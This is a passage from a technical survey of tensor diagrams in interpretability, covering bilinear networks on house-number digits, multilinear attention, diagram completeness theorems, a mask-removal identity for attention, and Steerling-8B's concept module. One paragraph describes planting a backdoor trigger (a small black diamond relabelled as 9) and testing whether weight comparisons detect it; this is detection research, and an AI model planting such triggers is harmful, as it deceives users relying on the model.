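They tested the method on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street-view photographs of house numbers. Their networks have one to four bilinear layers between an embedding matrix and a matrix that scores the ten digits. The baseline uses ReLU instead:

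| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than the ReLU networks at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes their accuracy as equal. Longer training also sometimes helped the ReLU networks but not the bilinear ones.

The analysis covers the three-layer network. Removing about 70 percent of the directions on its wires left the accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90 percent cost a little. That leaves roughly 77 and 26 of the 256 values per wire. Dooms and colleagues also computed an effective size for each wire, a count of directions weighted by their singular values, and compared it with what a separate singular value decomposition of each layer gives:

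| Wire | After embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer separately | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

The network seems to use most of its capacity when examined layer by layer, but it uses very little in relation to the output. However, the effective sizes are far smaller than the 77 values needed to keep the accuracy, so directions with small singular values still affect some predictions.

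The first wires look so small partly because the appended 1 dominates them. In layers 1 and 2, products with this constant make up about 90 percent of the tensor's size, so these layers mostly pass on weighted sums of their inputs. Without the constant, the effective size is about 14 on every wire, which Dooms and colleagues interpret as reflecting the number of dimensions in the dataset itself.

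The result is a weaker test of depth than it seems, because most of the multiplications happen in layer 3 and a network with one bilinear layer is only 1.6 points worse. The multiplications are still essential, since a purely linear model gets only 23 percent right on this dataset. Dooms and colleagues expect that deeper models may contain more complicated interactions across layers, which would be harder to interpret.

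The near-linear lower layers do make the network easy to visualize. Each row of the embedding matrix is an image, and the most important rows show edge detectors and rough digits. To visualize a whole digit, Dooms and colleagues took the eigenvectors of layer 3 for that digit, as in the single-layer method, and traced them back to the pixels through the linear part of the layers below. The strongest positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the next like its most prominent stroke. For 5, the negative eigenvectors show a stroke that would close the top and make it a 9.

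These pictures explain some predictions better than others. In one photograph of a 3 that could pass for a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect raised the score for 9. The network still narrowly predicted 3 because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9. Someone who kept only the few strongest directions would wrongly expect a 9.

### Transformers with multilinear attention

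A bilinear attention head multiplies five copies of its input, two for the queries, two for the keys and one for the values. Two layers of such heads give a polynomial of degree 25. Its tensor is also too large to write out, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can compare two such networks by joining their trees at the leaves and contracting upwards, which takes one Gram matrix per layer. For bilinear layers, each step needs only products of the factor matrices, so the method avoids the three-index tensors that use up the memory in Dooms and colleagues' algorithm.

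Symmetrising gets harder with depth. A single layer has two input wires to swap, but a deep tree has many leaves, and averaging over every way of rearranging them would require the full tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrise each layer separately. This can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. For example, one network can compute x₁² and x₂² and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

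Their largest test is a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP blocks and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 4 billion tokens and compared 101 checkpoints. Older measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, whereas theirs showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions between them. Their measure does not show what the model learned in each phase.

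In another experiment, they planted a backdoor in a one-layer house-number model by labelling as a 9 every training image that contained a small black diamond. The model then classified 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9s and still got 81 percent of clean test images right. Comparing outputs on clean images barely separated the checkpoints from before and after the attack (a score of 0.09, where higher means a sharper split). The similarity of the weight tensors scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Outputs on images with the diamond separated the checkpoints best, at 0.62, but an inspector would have to know about the diamond already. The weight comparison also requires a checkpoint from before the attack, which an inspector may not have.

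So analysis is well behind training. Riggs's largest fully bilinear transformers have roughly 170 times as many parameters as the largest model Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested. Those transformers aren't purely multilinear, because Riggs normalises the queries and keys in a way that no tensor diagram can express. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it is restricted to multilinear models.

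*TensorLens* (Atad et al., 2026) avoids the restriction by writing an ordinary transformer, including its attention, MLP blocks, normalisation and residual connections, as a single tensor that depends on the input as well as the weights. The tensor has four wires, a position wire and a residual wire at each end. The method extends frozen attention to the entire model and works on existing transformers, but each text needs its own tensor, so it can't show what the model would do on untried inputs.

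### Small rank and human meaning

An algorithm can find that a wire needs only 13 directions without anyone knowing what those directions mean. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates finding such structure from understanding it by splitting the length of an explanation into two terms. The first is the length of a description of the model's parts and how they connect, which a program can measure and reduce. The second is the length needed to relate those parts to ideas a person already has, which depends on the person. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it shortens the first term by more than it lengthens the second. It might not improve the explanation if, for instance, it replaces several parts that each match a familiar idea with one compact part that matches none.

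They conjecture that the two costs usually fall together, because a model that solves a task well will often rely on the same regularities people use to understand the task. Their formal guarantee that compression improves explanations assumes a measure of length that already ranks models by how easy they are to interpret, so it isn't evidence for the conjecture. The paper reports no experiments.

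The house-number network supports the conjecture, but it is an easy case. Every direction on its first wire is an image, so you can see a stroke or a digit by looking at it. In a language model, a direction on the residual stream is a list of numbers, so finding out what it stands for takes further work, such as searching for the texts on which it is active. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't attempt this for the language model they trained.

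## Proving an identity about attention masks with diagrams

Sliding a shape around a loop proved that Tr(AB) equals Tr(BA). A proof like this needs a definition of when two drawings are the same and a theorem that any two such drawings represent the same numbers.

### When two diagrams are equal

Two diagrams are the same drawing if their shapes and wires can be paired up so that paired shapes have the same label and paired wires connect the same places. It doesn't matter where the shapes are, how long the wires are or where they cross. The only order that matters is the order of the wires on each shape.

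Two diagrams are equal as calculations if they give the same result for every choice of arrays. Redrawing a diagram without changing its connections never changes the result, because the diagram stands for a sum over the values on its joined wires, and redrawing only changes the order in which the terms and factors are written.

André Joyal and Ross Street, two category theorists, proved in 1991 a more general result, which also covers diagrams whose wires aren't indices of arrays. It concerns the axioms of a monoidal category, the algebraic rules for doing operations one after another and side by side. One consequence of these axioms is that if f acts on one wire and g acts on another, it makes no difference which acts first:

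$$(f \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes g) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes g)(f \otimes \mathrm{Id})$$

In the drawing, f slides along its own wire past g. Joyal and Street showed that an equation follows from the axioms exactly when the drawing of one side can be deformed into the drawing of the other. *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (Selinger, 2009) gives two versions of this theorem. In the first, wires may not cross, so the deformation must stay in the plane, and the proof covers only deformations that keep every wire running from left to right. In the second, wires may cross and only the connections matter. Tensor diagrams also allow crossings, and their wires may bend.

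### Why no equation is missing

Joyal and Street's theorem covers equations that follow from the axioms, but it doesn't rule out that arrays of numbers obey others. Hasegawa, Hofmann and Plotkin proved in 2008 that if an equation between two diagrams holds for all arrays of all finite sizes, the two diagrams are the same drawing, so every such equation can be proved by redrawing. Selinger's *Finite dimensional Hilbert spaces are complete for dagger compact closed categories* (2012) simplified their proof and extended the result to complex arrays, where reflecting a shape also conjugates its entries.

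The proof constructs arrays that distinguish a given diagram from every other. For example, the loops Tr(AABBAB) and Tr(AABABB) have six matrices each, and no rotation turns one into the other. The arrays for the first loop are 6 by 6 matrices A and B, with one row and one column for each of its wires, numbered 1 to 6. Each shape in the loop sets one entry to 1, at the position given by the two wires it connects. A therefore has a 1 at (1, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 6), B has a 1 at (3, 4), (4, 5) and (6, 1), and all other entries are 0.

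A term of either trace is nonzero only if its wire values go once around the numbered loop in order. Starting from wire 1, the letters along the loop spell AABBAB, so the first trace is 1. They don't spell AABABB from any starting point, so the second trace is 0.

The general proof uses independent variables instead of 1s, so that terms from different routes stay distinct. The coefficient of the product of all the variables counts the ways of matching the two drawings. For Tr(AA) compared with itself, the coefficient is 2, because the loop matches itself both as drawn and after half a turn.

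Kissinger (2014), in *Finite matrices are complete for (dagger-)hypergraph categories*, proved the corresponding result for diagrams with copy tensors, including diagrams of real arrays. His theorem therefore covers the notation used for the networks above, apart from the bubbles. Before comparing two diagrams, one has to merge any dots that are joined. A connected group of dots equals a single dot with the same free wires, so two three-wired dots joined by a wire equal one dot with four wires.

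### What completeness does not cover

The theorem covers arrays of every size, but small arrays obey extra equations. For example, Tr(AABBAB) and Tr(AABABB) are both 7,413 for the two 2 by 2 matrices from the trace example. They are equal for every pair of 2 by 2 matrices, because the square of such a matrix is a linear combination of the matrix and the identity. Selinger credits this example to Bob Paré, and did not know whether arrays of size 3 are enough to tell all diagrams apart.

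The theorem also covers only plain equations, not statements of the form "if this holds, then so does that". For example, if real matrices F and G satisfy $(F^{\mathsf T}F)^2 = (G^{\mathsf T}G)^2$, then $F^{\mathsf T}F = G^{\mathsf T}G$, because a positive semidefinite matrix has only one positive semidefinite square root. Selinger shows that the complex version of this statement holds for all arrays but doesn't follow from the axioms, so redrawing diagrams can't prove it.

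For someone reading a trained network, the larger gap is that the network has one particular set of weights. Two different diagrams give different results for some arrays, but they may give the same result for the arrays in the network. In the hand-built induction head, the product of two weight matrices acted as an identity, so it became a bare wire. That replacement was correct for those weights and wrong for almost any others. The theorem also doesn't cover approximate equality. Dooms and colleagues cut most of the directions out of their house-number network with little loss of accuracy, but the diagrams before and after the cut are different. Using such a fact in a diagram requires adding it as an extra rule and measuring the error separately.

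### Two meanings of side by side

Neural network programs multiply and add, but they also copy and drop values, join lists end to end and fill gaps. In *Graphical einops*, Wang-Maścianica and Khatri (2026) aim to prove facts about such programs with diagrams, and they begin with a conflict between two drawing traditions.

Verret's drawings had already run into this conflict over parallel wires. In a Penrose diagram, the sizes of parallel wires multiply, so v = (5, 6) and w = (2, 3, 1) placed side by side stand for the six products 10, 15, 5, 12, 18 and 6. In a computation graph, the flowchart of a program, the sizes add, so the same drawing stands for the five numbers 5, 6, 2, 3 and 1.

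A program can ignore w and keep v if it has the five numbers, but not if it has only the six products, because the vectors (10, 12) and (1, 1.5, 0.5) give the same six products as v and w. Fox's 1976 theorem generalizes this. If every value can be copied and dropped, and every operation respects copying and dropping, then drawing values side by side must mean the plain list. Respecting copying means that copying an operation's result is the same as running the operation on two copies of its input. A copy tensor doesn't provide this kind of copying, since it duplicates only basis vectors.

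Selinger's survey shows that adding copying and dropping for all values to Penrose's bendable wires would make all matrices of the same shape equal. Bending the output wire of a matrix turns it into an operation with two inputs and no output. If every value can be dropped, dropping both inputs is the only such operation.

### Tubes around a wire

Wang-Maścianica and Khatri accept the computation graph's reading. A wire in their diagrams carries one real number, the drawing runs from left to right, and wires side by side form a list. To avoid drawing 768 wires, they draw one wire inside a tube of size 768. The tube means that its contents occur 768 times. A tensor with several indices has several nested tubes, one for each index, or axis. For three tokens with two entries each, with ReLU applied to every entry, the drawing is:

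```
═══════════════════════════   tube of size 3 (tokens)
 ─────────────────────────    tube of size 2 (entries)
 ·········[ReLU]··········    wire carrying one number
 ─────────────────────────
═══════════════════════════
```

When tubes are nested, their sizes multiply again, so a tube of size 2 repeated three times holds six numbers. Taken alone, the upper edges of the tubes are the two wires of the ordinary tensor diagram, so one picture contains both notations. A nonlinear function needs no bubble here because the tubes around it show that it acts on one number at a time.

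The paper's title refers to einops, a Python library by Alex Rogozhnikov in which short text patterns rearrange arrays. For example, the pattern `'b h w c -> b c h w'` moves the last axis to second place. Rearranging, repeating and slicing only copy numbers from input positions to output positions, so a table listing the source of each output position describes them completely. If the sources are input positions 1, 1 and 2, the input (5, 6, 7) becomes (5, 5, 6), with the 5 repeated and the 7 dropped. An output position with no source receives a fixed filler value, which is how padding works.

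The main rule of the notation is that an operation applied separately at every position can slide past any such rearrangement. Let the table r give the source r(y) of each output position y, and let h be the operation. Rearranging the input a and then applying h gives $h(a_{r(y)})$ at position y, and so does applying h first and then rearranging. For example, swapping the entries of (−1, 4) gives (4, −1), which ReLU turns into (4, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (0, 4), and swapping then gives (4, 0). The bubble in Taylor's diagrams marks where rearranging has to stop, but this rule allows some rearrangements to pass a nonlinear function.

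With padding, the rule requires only that h turn the old filler into the new one. ReLU leaves a filler of 0 unchanged. The exponential function turns 0 into 1, so padding with 0 before the exponential is the same as padding with 1 after it.

Wang-Maścianica and Khatri call the rule "sliding spectacles" because the symbol for a rearrangement, which brackets the tube at its upper and lower edges, looks like spectacles.

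### Permuting the queries

In an attention layer without a mask, the calculation for one query uses all the keys and values but none of the other queries. In the tube drawing, the tube for query positions therefore runs from the input to the output, and everything else happens inside it. Softmax acts along the tube for key positions, which is one of the inner tubes. A permutation of the query positions acts on the outer tube, so it can slide from the input end to the output end. This shows that permuting the queries permutes the outputs in the same way.

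The example head from GPT-2's architecture had the queries 0.5, 1 and 1 and the keys 0, 1.1 and 0. Without a mask, the first query has the weights (0.27, 0.46, 0.27) and the second has (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Swapping these two queries swaps their rows of weights.

The causal mask breaks this identity because each row of the mask applies to a fixed position. After the swap, the query 0.5 is in second position and can attend to two tokens, which gives it the weights (0.37, 0.63, 0). Neither row of the original pattern had these weights. The identity holds only if the rows of the mask move with the queries.

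Permuting the keys and the values together leaves the output of an unmasked layer unchanged. The proof needs two more rules, that softmax commutes with permutations and that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So if the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, an unmasked layer's output for each token doesn't depend on the order of the input, unless position vectors or similar signals encode that order. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri cite a 2022 experiment by Haviv and colleagues in which a causal mask was enough for language models to learn about position without position vectors.

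### Masked attention without a mask

Their main identity removes the mask. Let Q, K and V be the matrices of queries, keys and values, d the head size, and μ(i) the set of positions that query i may see. Masked attention gives each query the same output as ordinary attention over the tokens in μ(i) alone:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_\mu(Q, K, V)_i = \sum_{j \in \mu(i)} \frac{\exp(Q_i \cdot K_j / \sqrt d)}{\sum_{l \in \mu(i)} \exp(Q_i \cdot K_l / \sqrt d)}\, V_j$$

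With three tokens and a causal mask, the visible sets are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Instead of masking, a program can copy the keys and values so that every query has its own short list. That takes six copies:

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For query | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Source token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Key | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
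| Weight | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Softmax acts on each query's copies separately. The outputs are (1, 0) for the first query, (1, 0.75) for the second and (1.2, 0.6) for the third, the same as the masked head's. No score was set to minus infinity, because the hidden tokens never entered the calculation.

The proof by diagram changes one program into the other in ten small steps. Two operations do most of the work. Trimming takes the 3 by 3 grid of query and key positions and keeps the six visible cells. Filling puts six numbers back on the grid and writes a filler into the three hidden cells. Filling and then trimming changes nothing, while trimming and then filling overwrites the hidden cells, which is what a mask does. The ten steps can be grouped into six:

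1. The six copied keys are the same as a full grid of keys, repeated for each query and then trimmed. The same goes for the values, and the queries can be repeated along the rows and trimmed to match.
2. Each score uses only the query and the key in its own cell, so the trimming slides past the scoring. The program now computes nine scores and trims them to six.
3. Fill the six scores with minus infinity and trim them again, which changes nothing.
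4. A score of minus infinity gets a weight of 0 and leaves the other weights in its row as they were. Softmax can therefore act on complete rows, and the trimming moves after it. The second row is (0, 1.1, −∞), its weights are (0.25, 0.75, 0), and trimming leaves (0.25, 0.75).
5. Adding zeros doesn't change a sum, so the program can fill the hidden cells with 0 before it adds up the weighted values. Since 0 times any value is 0, the hidden values no longer matter, and the values don't need trimming.
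6. What remains is a grid of nine scores, trimmed, filled with minus infinity, put through softmax and multiplied by the ordinary values. This is masked attention.

These steps don't depend on the causal mask, so the identity holds for any choice of visible sets. A query with an empty visible set needs separate treatment, because weights over an empty set can't add up to 1. In the theorem, its output is a default, such as the zero vector. For example, the first row of the ideal previous-token pattern was all zeros, so the first query's output is the zero vector.

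Step 5 claims that 0 times anything is 0, which is true for real numbers, but in a computer's arithmetic 0 times minus infinity gives an error value. The code that Wang-Maścianica and Khatri print beside the diagrams passes minus infinity as the filler for the values in eight of its eleven versions. If the trimming function stored that filler, the later of these eight versions would return error values, so a working program needs a finite filler there.

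Ordinary algebra proves the identity faster, because every hidden token adds $e^{-\infty} = 0$ to the denominator and nothing to the weighted sum. The diagram proof is longer, but it shows how to turn one program into the other without changing its output at any step. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri compare the diagrams with the eleven versions of the code, which prove the same thing but are much harder to check.

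The identity also explains several ways of reducing the computation in attention, all in use before the paper. One is packing, where several short documents share one sequence and each query attends only to its own document. With documents of lengths 2 and 3, the full grid has 25 scores and the two separate grids have 4 + 9 = 13. In the paper's best test of packing, the separate grids ran about 9 times as fast as the full one, compared with the 10 times predicted from the share of visible cells. Another method is sliding-window attention, where each query attends only to the most recent tokens. Its measured speed-up was 73 to 95 percent of the theoretical maximum. All the measurements come from a single Apple computer, and the packing and sliding-window tests used synthetic inputs.

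### Which equalities a program could check

Equality is decidable for programs that only rearrange, copy, drop and pad numbers and apply functions at single positions, meaning that a procedure can always determine whether two such programs are equal. For each program, the procedure slides all the functions to one end of the diagram and combines the rearrangements into a single table of sources. It then compares the two tables entry by entry.

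This would help with the previous-token matrix in the hand-built induction head. For three tokens, the matrix that copies each token to the next position has the table (none, 1, 2), while the reversed matrix in Taylor's published code has (2, 3, none). The einsum runs with either matrix because they have the same shape, but their tables differ in every entry.

The procedure treats a function as just a name, so it cannot use the fact that applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once unless someone supplies that as a rule. Rearrangements cannot slide past operations that combine several positions, such as sums, maxima, softmax and whole attention layers, unless the user has declared a rule for this and justified it separately. The proof of the mask identity used such rules for softmax, sums and products with 0, so it falls outside what the procedure can decide.

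Wang-Maścianica and Khatri are inconsistent about the scope of the guarantee. Their introduction extends it to any finite set of declared rules, which can't be right for arbitrary rules. For some finite lists of rules for replacing strings of symbols, no algorithm can decide whether two strings are equivalent, and a row of boxes on a wire is such a string. They are more careful in a note to their comparison table, which excludes reductions and softmax from the guarantee. They describe the program that would carry out the check as work in progress, so for now a person has to verify the diagrams.

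### Other diagram systems

The same comparison table rates earlier notations for neural networks. Besides named tensor notation and tensorgrad, it includes Vincent Abbott's neural circuit diagrams (2024) and the notation of *On the anatomy of attention* (2024), by Khatri, Laakkonen, Liu and Wang-Maścianica. These last two also draw data flowing in one direction and mark operations that repeat along an axis, and Wang-Maścianica and Khatri name them as the closest precedents for their tubes. In outline, the ratings are:

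| System | One-way flow | Copying and dropping | Packing and padding | Rules for proofs | Decides equality of rearrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose diagrams | no | partly | no | redrawing and merging dots | partly |
| Named tensor notation | not applicable | partly | no | no | no |
| tensorgrad | no | yes | no | symbolic | partly |
| Neural circuit diagrams | yes | yes | no | informal | no |
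| Anatomy of attention | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Graphical einops | yes | yes | yes | sliding rule | yes |

Graphical einops gets the best rating in every column, but its inventors chose the columns and gave the ratings, including the low ones for their own earlier notation. Some of the low ratings also reflect different aims, since Chiang, Rush and Barak deliberately left operations like packing out of named tensor notation.

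Tensorgrad's rating is too low for anyone who works with gradients, because the table has no column for derivatives. Tensorgrad computes them to any order and turns them into PyTorch code, while Wang-Maścianica and Khatri list them as future work. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri also suggest that tubes could give a precise meaning to the drawings interpretability researchers make of heads reading from and writing to the residual stream, but they call this speculative and don't try it.

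## Steerling-8B on one page, and whether the drawing helps readers

Barbiero applies tensor diagrams to Steerling-8B, a much larger model than the earlier cases and one designed to be interpretable from the start. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released it in February 2026. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token it writes to its input, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

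### A model with named concepts

Steerling-8B fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats this with the new token in place until the block is full. Each position can attend to its whole block and to all earlier blocks. After 32 layers, each position has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which an ordinary model would multiply by an output matrix to score the possible tokens.

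*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the makers' technical report, describes the concept module that comes before this last step. The module scores the hidden state against 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and 101,196 unnamed ones that the model forms during training. It multiplies each concept's vector of 4,096 numbers by the concept's score and adds up the results to get the part of the hidden state that the concepts account for. The module holds about 4 percent of the model's parameters.

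Steerling-8B's base model averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 48.2 to 67.3 percent. After instruction training, Steerling-8B falls further behind, scoring 33.6 percent on six benchmarks against 27.9 to 55.4 percent for five other models. Barbiero calls it a frontier model, which is true only among models designed to be interpretable.

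### From embedding to output

Barbiero's drawing translates into 33 lines of PyTorch, with steps numbered from 0 to 14. Steps 0 to 7 are one transformer layer with a single attention head, drawn much like the GPT-2 head, and an MLP block. The remaining steps are the concept module and the output matrix. In outline:

```
   h  (hidden state)
   │
   ├───[Ws]── sigmoid ── top-k ──[Ks]──┐
   ├───[Wu]── sigmoid ── top-k ──[Ku]──+
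   │                                   │
   −───────────────────────────────────┤
   │                                   │
   +───────────────────────────────────┘
   │
 [Wh]
   │
 scores for each token
```

The upper branch handles the named concepts and the lower branch the unnamed ones. Step 8 multiplies h by Ws and Wu. For the named concepts, the einsum is `'te,ek->tk'`, which sums over the residual wire e and leaves one score for each token t and concept k. A sigmoid then turns each score into a number between 0 and 1.

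Step 9, the top-k selection, keeps the largest scores and sets the others to zero. The finished model keeps 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so at most 160 of nearly 135,000 contribute. Whether a score is kept depends on the other scores, so top-k needs a bubble, as softmax does. For a single input, a diagram can also show the selection as a vector of 0s and 1s attached by a dot to the concept wire, like the gates of a ReLU network.

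Step 10 multiplies the surviving scores by the concept vectors in Ks and Ku, and step 11 adds the two results. For a small example, let h be (4, 3), with three concepts:

| Concept | Score | Vector | Score times vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, named | 0.5 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |
| B, named | 0.25 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C, unnamed | 0.5 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

If top-k keeps one concept of each kind, B drops out, and A and C add up to (3, 2).

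### Subtracting a vector and adding it back

Step 12 subtracts (3, 2) from the hidden state, which leaves the remainder (1, 1). Step 13 adds (3, 2) back and gets (4, 3) again, so the output matrix receives the same vector it would without the module. Madsen and colleagues confirm in an appendix that the concept parts and the remainder always sum to h.

The two steps matter because the output matrix is linear, so it can act on each part separately. If its row for some token is (2, −1), the token's score is 2 · 4 − 3 = 5. Concept A contributes 3, concept C contributes 1, and the remainder contributes 1. This split is exact for every token's score.

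The split would be equally exact with the wrong concepts. If A's vector were (0, 6), A would contribute −3, C would still contribute 1, and the remainder would grow to (3, −1) and contribute 7, for the same total of 5. The remainder contains whatever the concepts miss, so an exact split doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction. To judge that, we need to know how large the remainder is and how much the model relies on it.

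Guide Labs calls the remainder a "small correction term" in the description of its released code, but the report's own test suggests that the model depends on it more than that phrase implies. Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the remainder. Without it, the loss was considerably higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options, was about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

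In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions before instruction training and 89.3 percent after it. This measure ignores the contributions' signs. If the named concepts contribute 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones −9 and the remainder 1, the concepts account for 95 percent by this measure, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2. The measure also counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model that relied almost entirely on unnamed concepts could still score high.

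The split also provides a place to edit the model. Setting A's score to 0 between steps 12 and 13 leaves the remainder at (1, 1), so the hidden state becomes (2, 2) and the token's score falls from 5 to 2. Setting A's score to 0 before step 12 has no effect, because the remainder grows by exactly the amount removed from A's contribution. In the drawing, both edits change the same concept vector, and a reader has to notice that this vector enters the main line twice to see why their effects differ.

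Madsen and colleagues mostly steer the model further up, by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers. Just after pretraining, this made the target concept more prominent than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but it also damaged the text. The combined score for concept and text quality was 1.02 for steering and 1.16 for prompting, averaged over 72 concepts and scored by another language model. Roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. The researchers then trained the model to respond to injected concepts in several short phases, after which the combined score for steering was 1.15. So an exact split did not by itself make the concepts usable as controls.

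*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced Steerling-8B's predicted concept scores with chosen values. The conclusion in its subtitle, that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors, covers several methods and a second model besides Steerling-8B. The paper also calls the 33,732 concepts medical, although the makers' library comes mostly from general web text.

### The same drawing for different training

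The two branches of the concept module look the same apart from their labels, but they learn in different ways. Barbiero makes this point with two older designs, the sparse encoder and the concept bottleneck. A sparse encoder computes the feature activations in a sparse autoencoder, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature means. A concept bottleneck is trained on examples that people or programs have labelled with concepts. Both multiply the hidden state by a matrix and apply a function, so they have the same diagram and einsum, `'d,dk->k'`. Only the training loss and the meaning of the outputs differ.

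Steerling-8B contains both kinds of branch. Labels train the named one, and they come from another neural network. Madsen and colleagues collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into the 33,732 concepts, and trained a classifier to assign these to about 11 billion chunks of text. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the scores of the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

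$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

For scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.9 · 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.64. The loss then pushes the result towards 1 or 0, depending on the label.

The unnamed branch learns to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts. Another loss penalises it for repeating what the named concepts represent. The drawing shows only how the model computes its output, so it omits these losses.

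One operation in the code matters only during training. The unnamed branch reads `Z.detach()` instead of `Z`. This is a stop-gradient, which blocks the corrections that training sends back but passes the values forward unchanged, so in a tensor diagram it is a bare wire. Errors in the named concepts can therefore change the whole network during training, while errors in the unnamed concepts cannot change the layers below. Madsen and colleagues also describe a second stop-gradient, after the unnamed branch, which Barbiero's code leaves out.

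Because of this cancellation, training the printed code on token prediction would give the concept matrices no gradient. Raising any entry of the concept vector lowers the remainder by the same amount, so the output stays the same and its derivative with respect to the concept vector is zero. Steerling-8B avoids this with dropout on the remainder, which sets some of its entries to zero at random during training. In the example, dropping the remainder's first entry changes the output's first entry from 4 to 3, all of which comes from the concepts. The dropout rate was 10 percent in pretraining and 30 percent later. Barbiero's code has dropout in the attention and MLP blocks, but not on the remainder.

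A commenter in *Steerling-8B*, a forum discussion of the release, described the design as a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output, plus a loss that ties the autoencoder's activations to labels. The commenter worried that such training could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. The steering results partly address this concern, because adding a concept's vector does change the text. They don't show that the concepts credited for an ordinary sentence caused the model to write it. A concept may also carry information that its label leaves out. In the makers' example, a "sports" concept could also encode gender, though its contribution to the score would still be correct.

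### Checking the three benefits

Barbiero claims that the diagram shows the global structure at a glance. His example is that Steerling-8B is a residual model, in which the gradient can flow from the output straight back to the input. The left-hand line in the outline does show this. It also corrects an impression given by the model's makers, Madsen and colleagues, who call the module a bottleneck and write that the architecture forces every prediction through the concept representation. In the original concept bottleneck, from 2020, the predictor received only the concepts. In Steerling-8B, the remainder lets everything else through as well, and the drawing makes this bypass easy to see. But GPT-2 is a residual model too, so this feature does little to distinguish Steerling-8B.

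Barbiero also says that the diagram maps one to one onto code, which helps with reproducing the model faithfully. Of the 33 lines, 15 are einsums. The others are additions, a scaling, and functions such as softmax, dropout and top-k. He acknowledges that masks and top-k, like nonlinear functions, need ad hoc additions, and together these make up a large part of the drawing. The drawing does match his code, but his code differs from the model in the makers' report:

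| Part | Barbiero | Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A vector added to each embedding | Rotary encoding |
| Mask | Causal | Causal between blocks of 64 tokens, open within a block |
| MLP block | One function between two matrices | SwiGLU |
| Normalisation | Layer norm before the MLP block | A different norm, also applied to queries and keys |
| Embedding and output matrices | Two matrices | One shared matrix |
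| Vectors of unnamed concepts | One matrix | Two matrices joined by a wire of size 256 |

Barbiero mentions only two simplifications, leaving out the batch and all but one attention head, though he says he draws only the essential operations. Some of the other differences between the drawing and the model affect what a reader could conclude. With a causal mask, the first token of a block attends only to itself and earlier blocks, but in Steerling-8B it also attends to the 63 tokens after it. The shared matrix occurs twice, so its derivative has two terms. Splitting the vectors of the unnamed concepts into two matrices reduces them from 414 million numbers to 27 million, and tensor diagrams show this kind of reduction well.

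The printed code also has a mistake in step 0. It looks up the position vectors with `'ti,ie->te'`, but the first tensor is X, the matrix that identifies the tokens. The einsum fails unless the position matrix has one row for each word in the vocabulary, and even then a word gets the same position vector wherever it occurs. The first tensor should be a matrix that identifies positions.

The remaining claim is that every step has a geometric reading. That reading works well for the softmax step, which Barbiero describes as a convex combination. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the mixture lies between the value vectors. In the GPT-2 example, the mixture (1.2, 0.6) lies inside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

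Barbiero's reading of step 12, that the subtraction removes the concept information from the hidden state, is wrong. In the small example, the remainder (1, 1) points in nearly the same direction as concept A's vector (4, 2), with a cosine of 0.95. Removing everything along that direction from the hidden state would leave (−0.4, 0.8), and even then information about a concept could survive, because it need not lie along a single direction. Madsen and colleagues found they had to add a loss that keeps the remainder independent of the named concepts.

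The other limit Barbiero gives is that diagrams of full frontier architectures quickly become too large for a conference paper. He recommends combining small tensor diagrams with a coarser picture of the overall structure. His drawing of Steerling-8B covers one of the 32 layers, so the coarser picture would have to show that the layer repeats and which details change from layer to layer.

### What is known about readers

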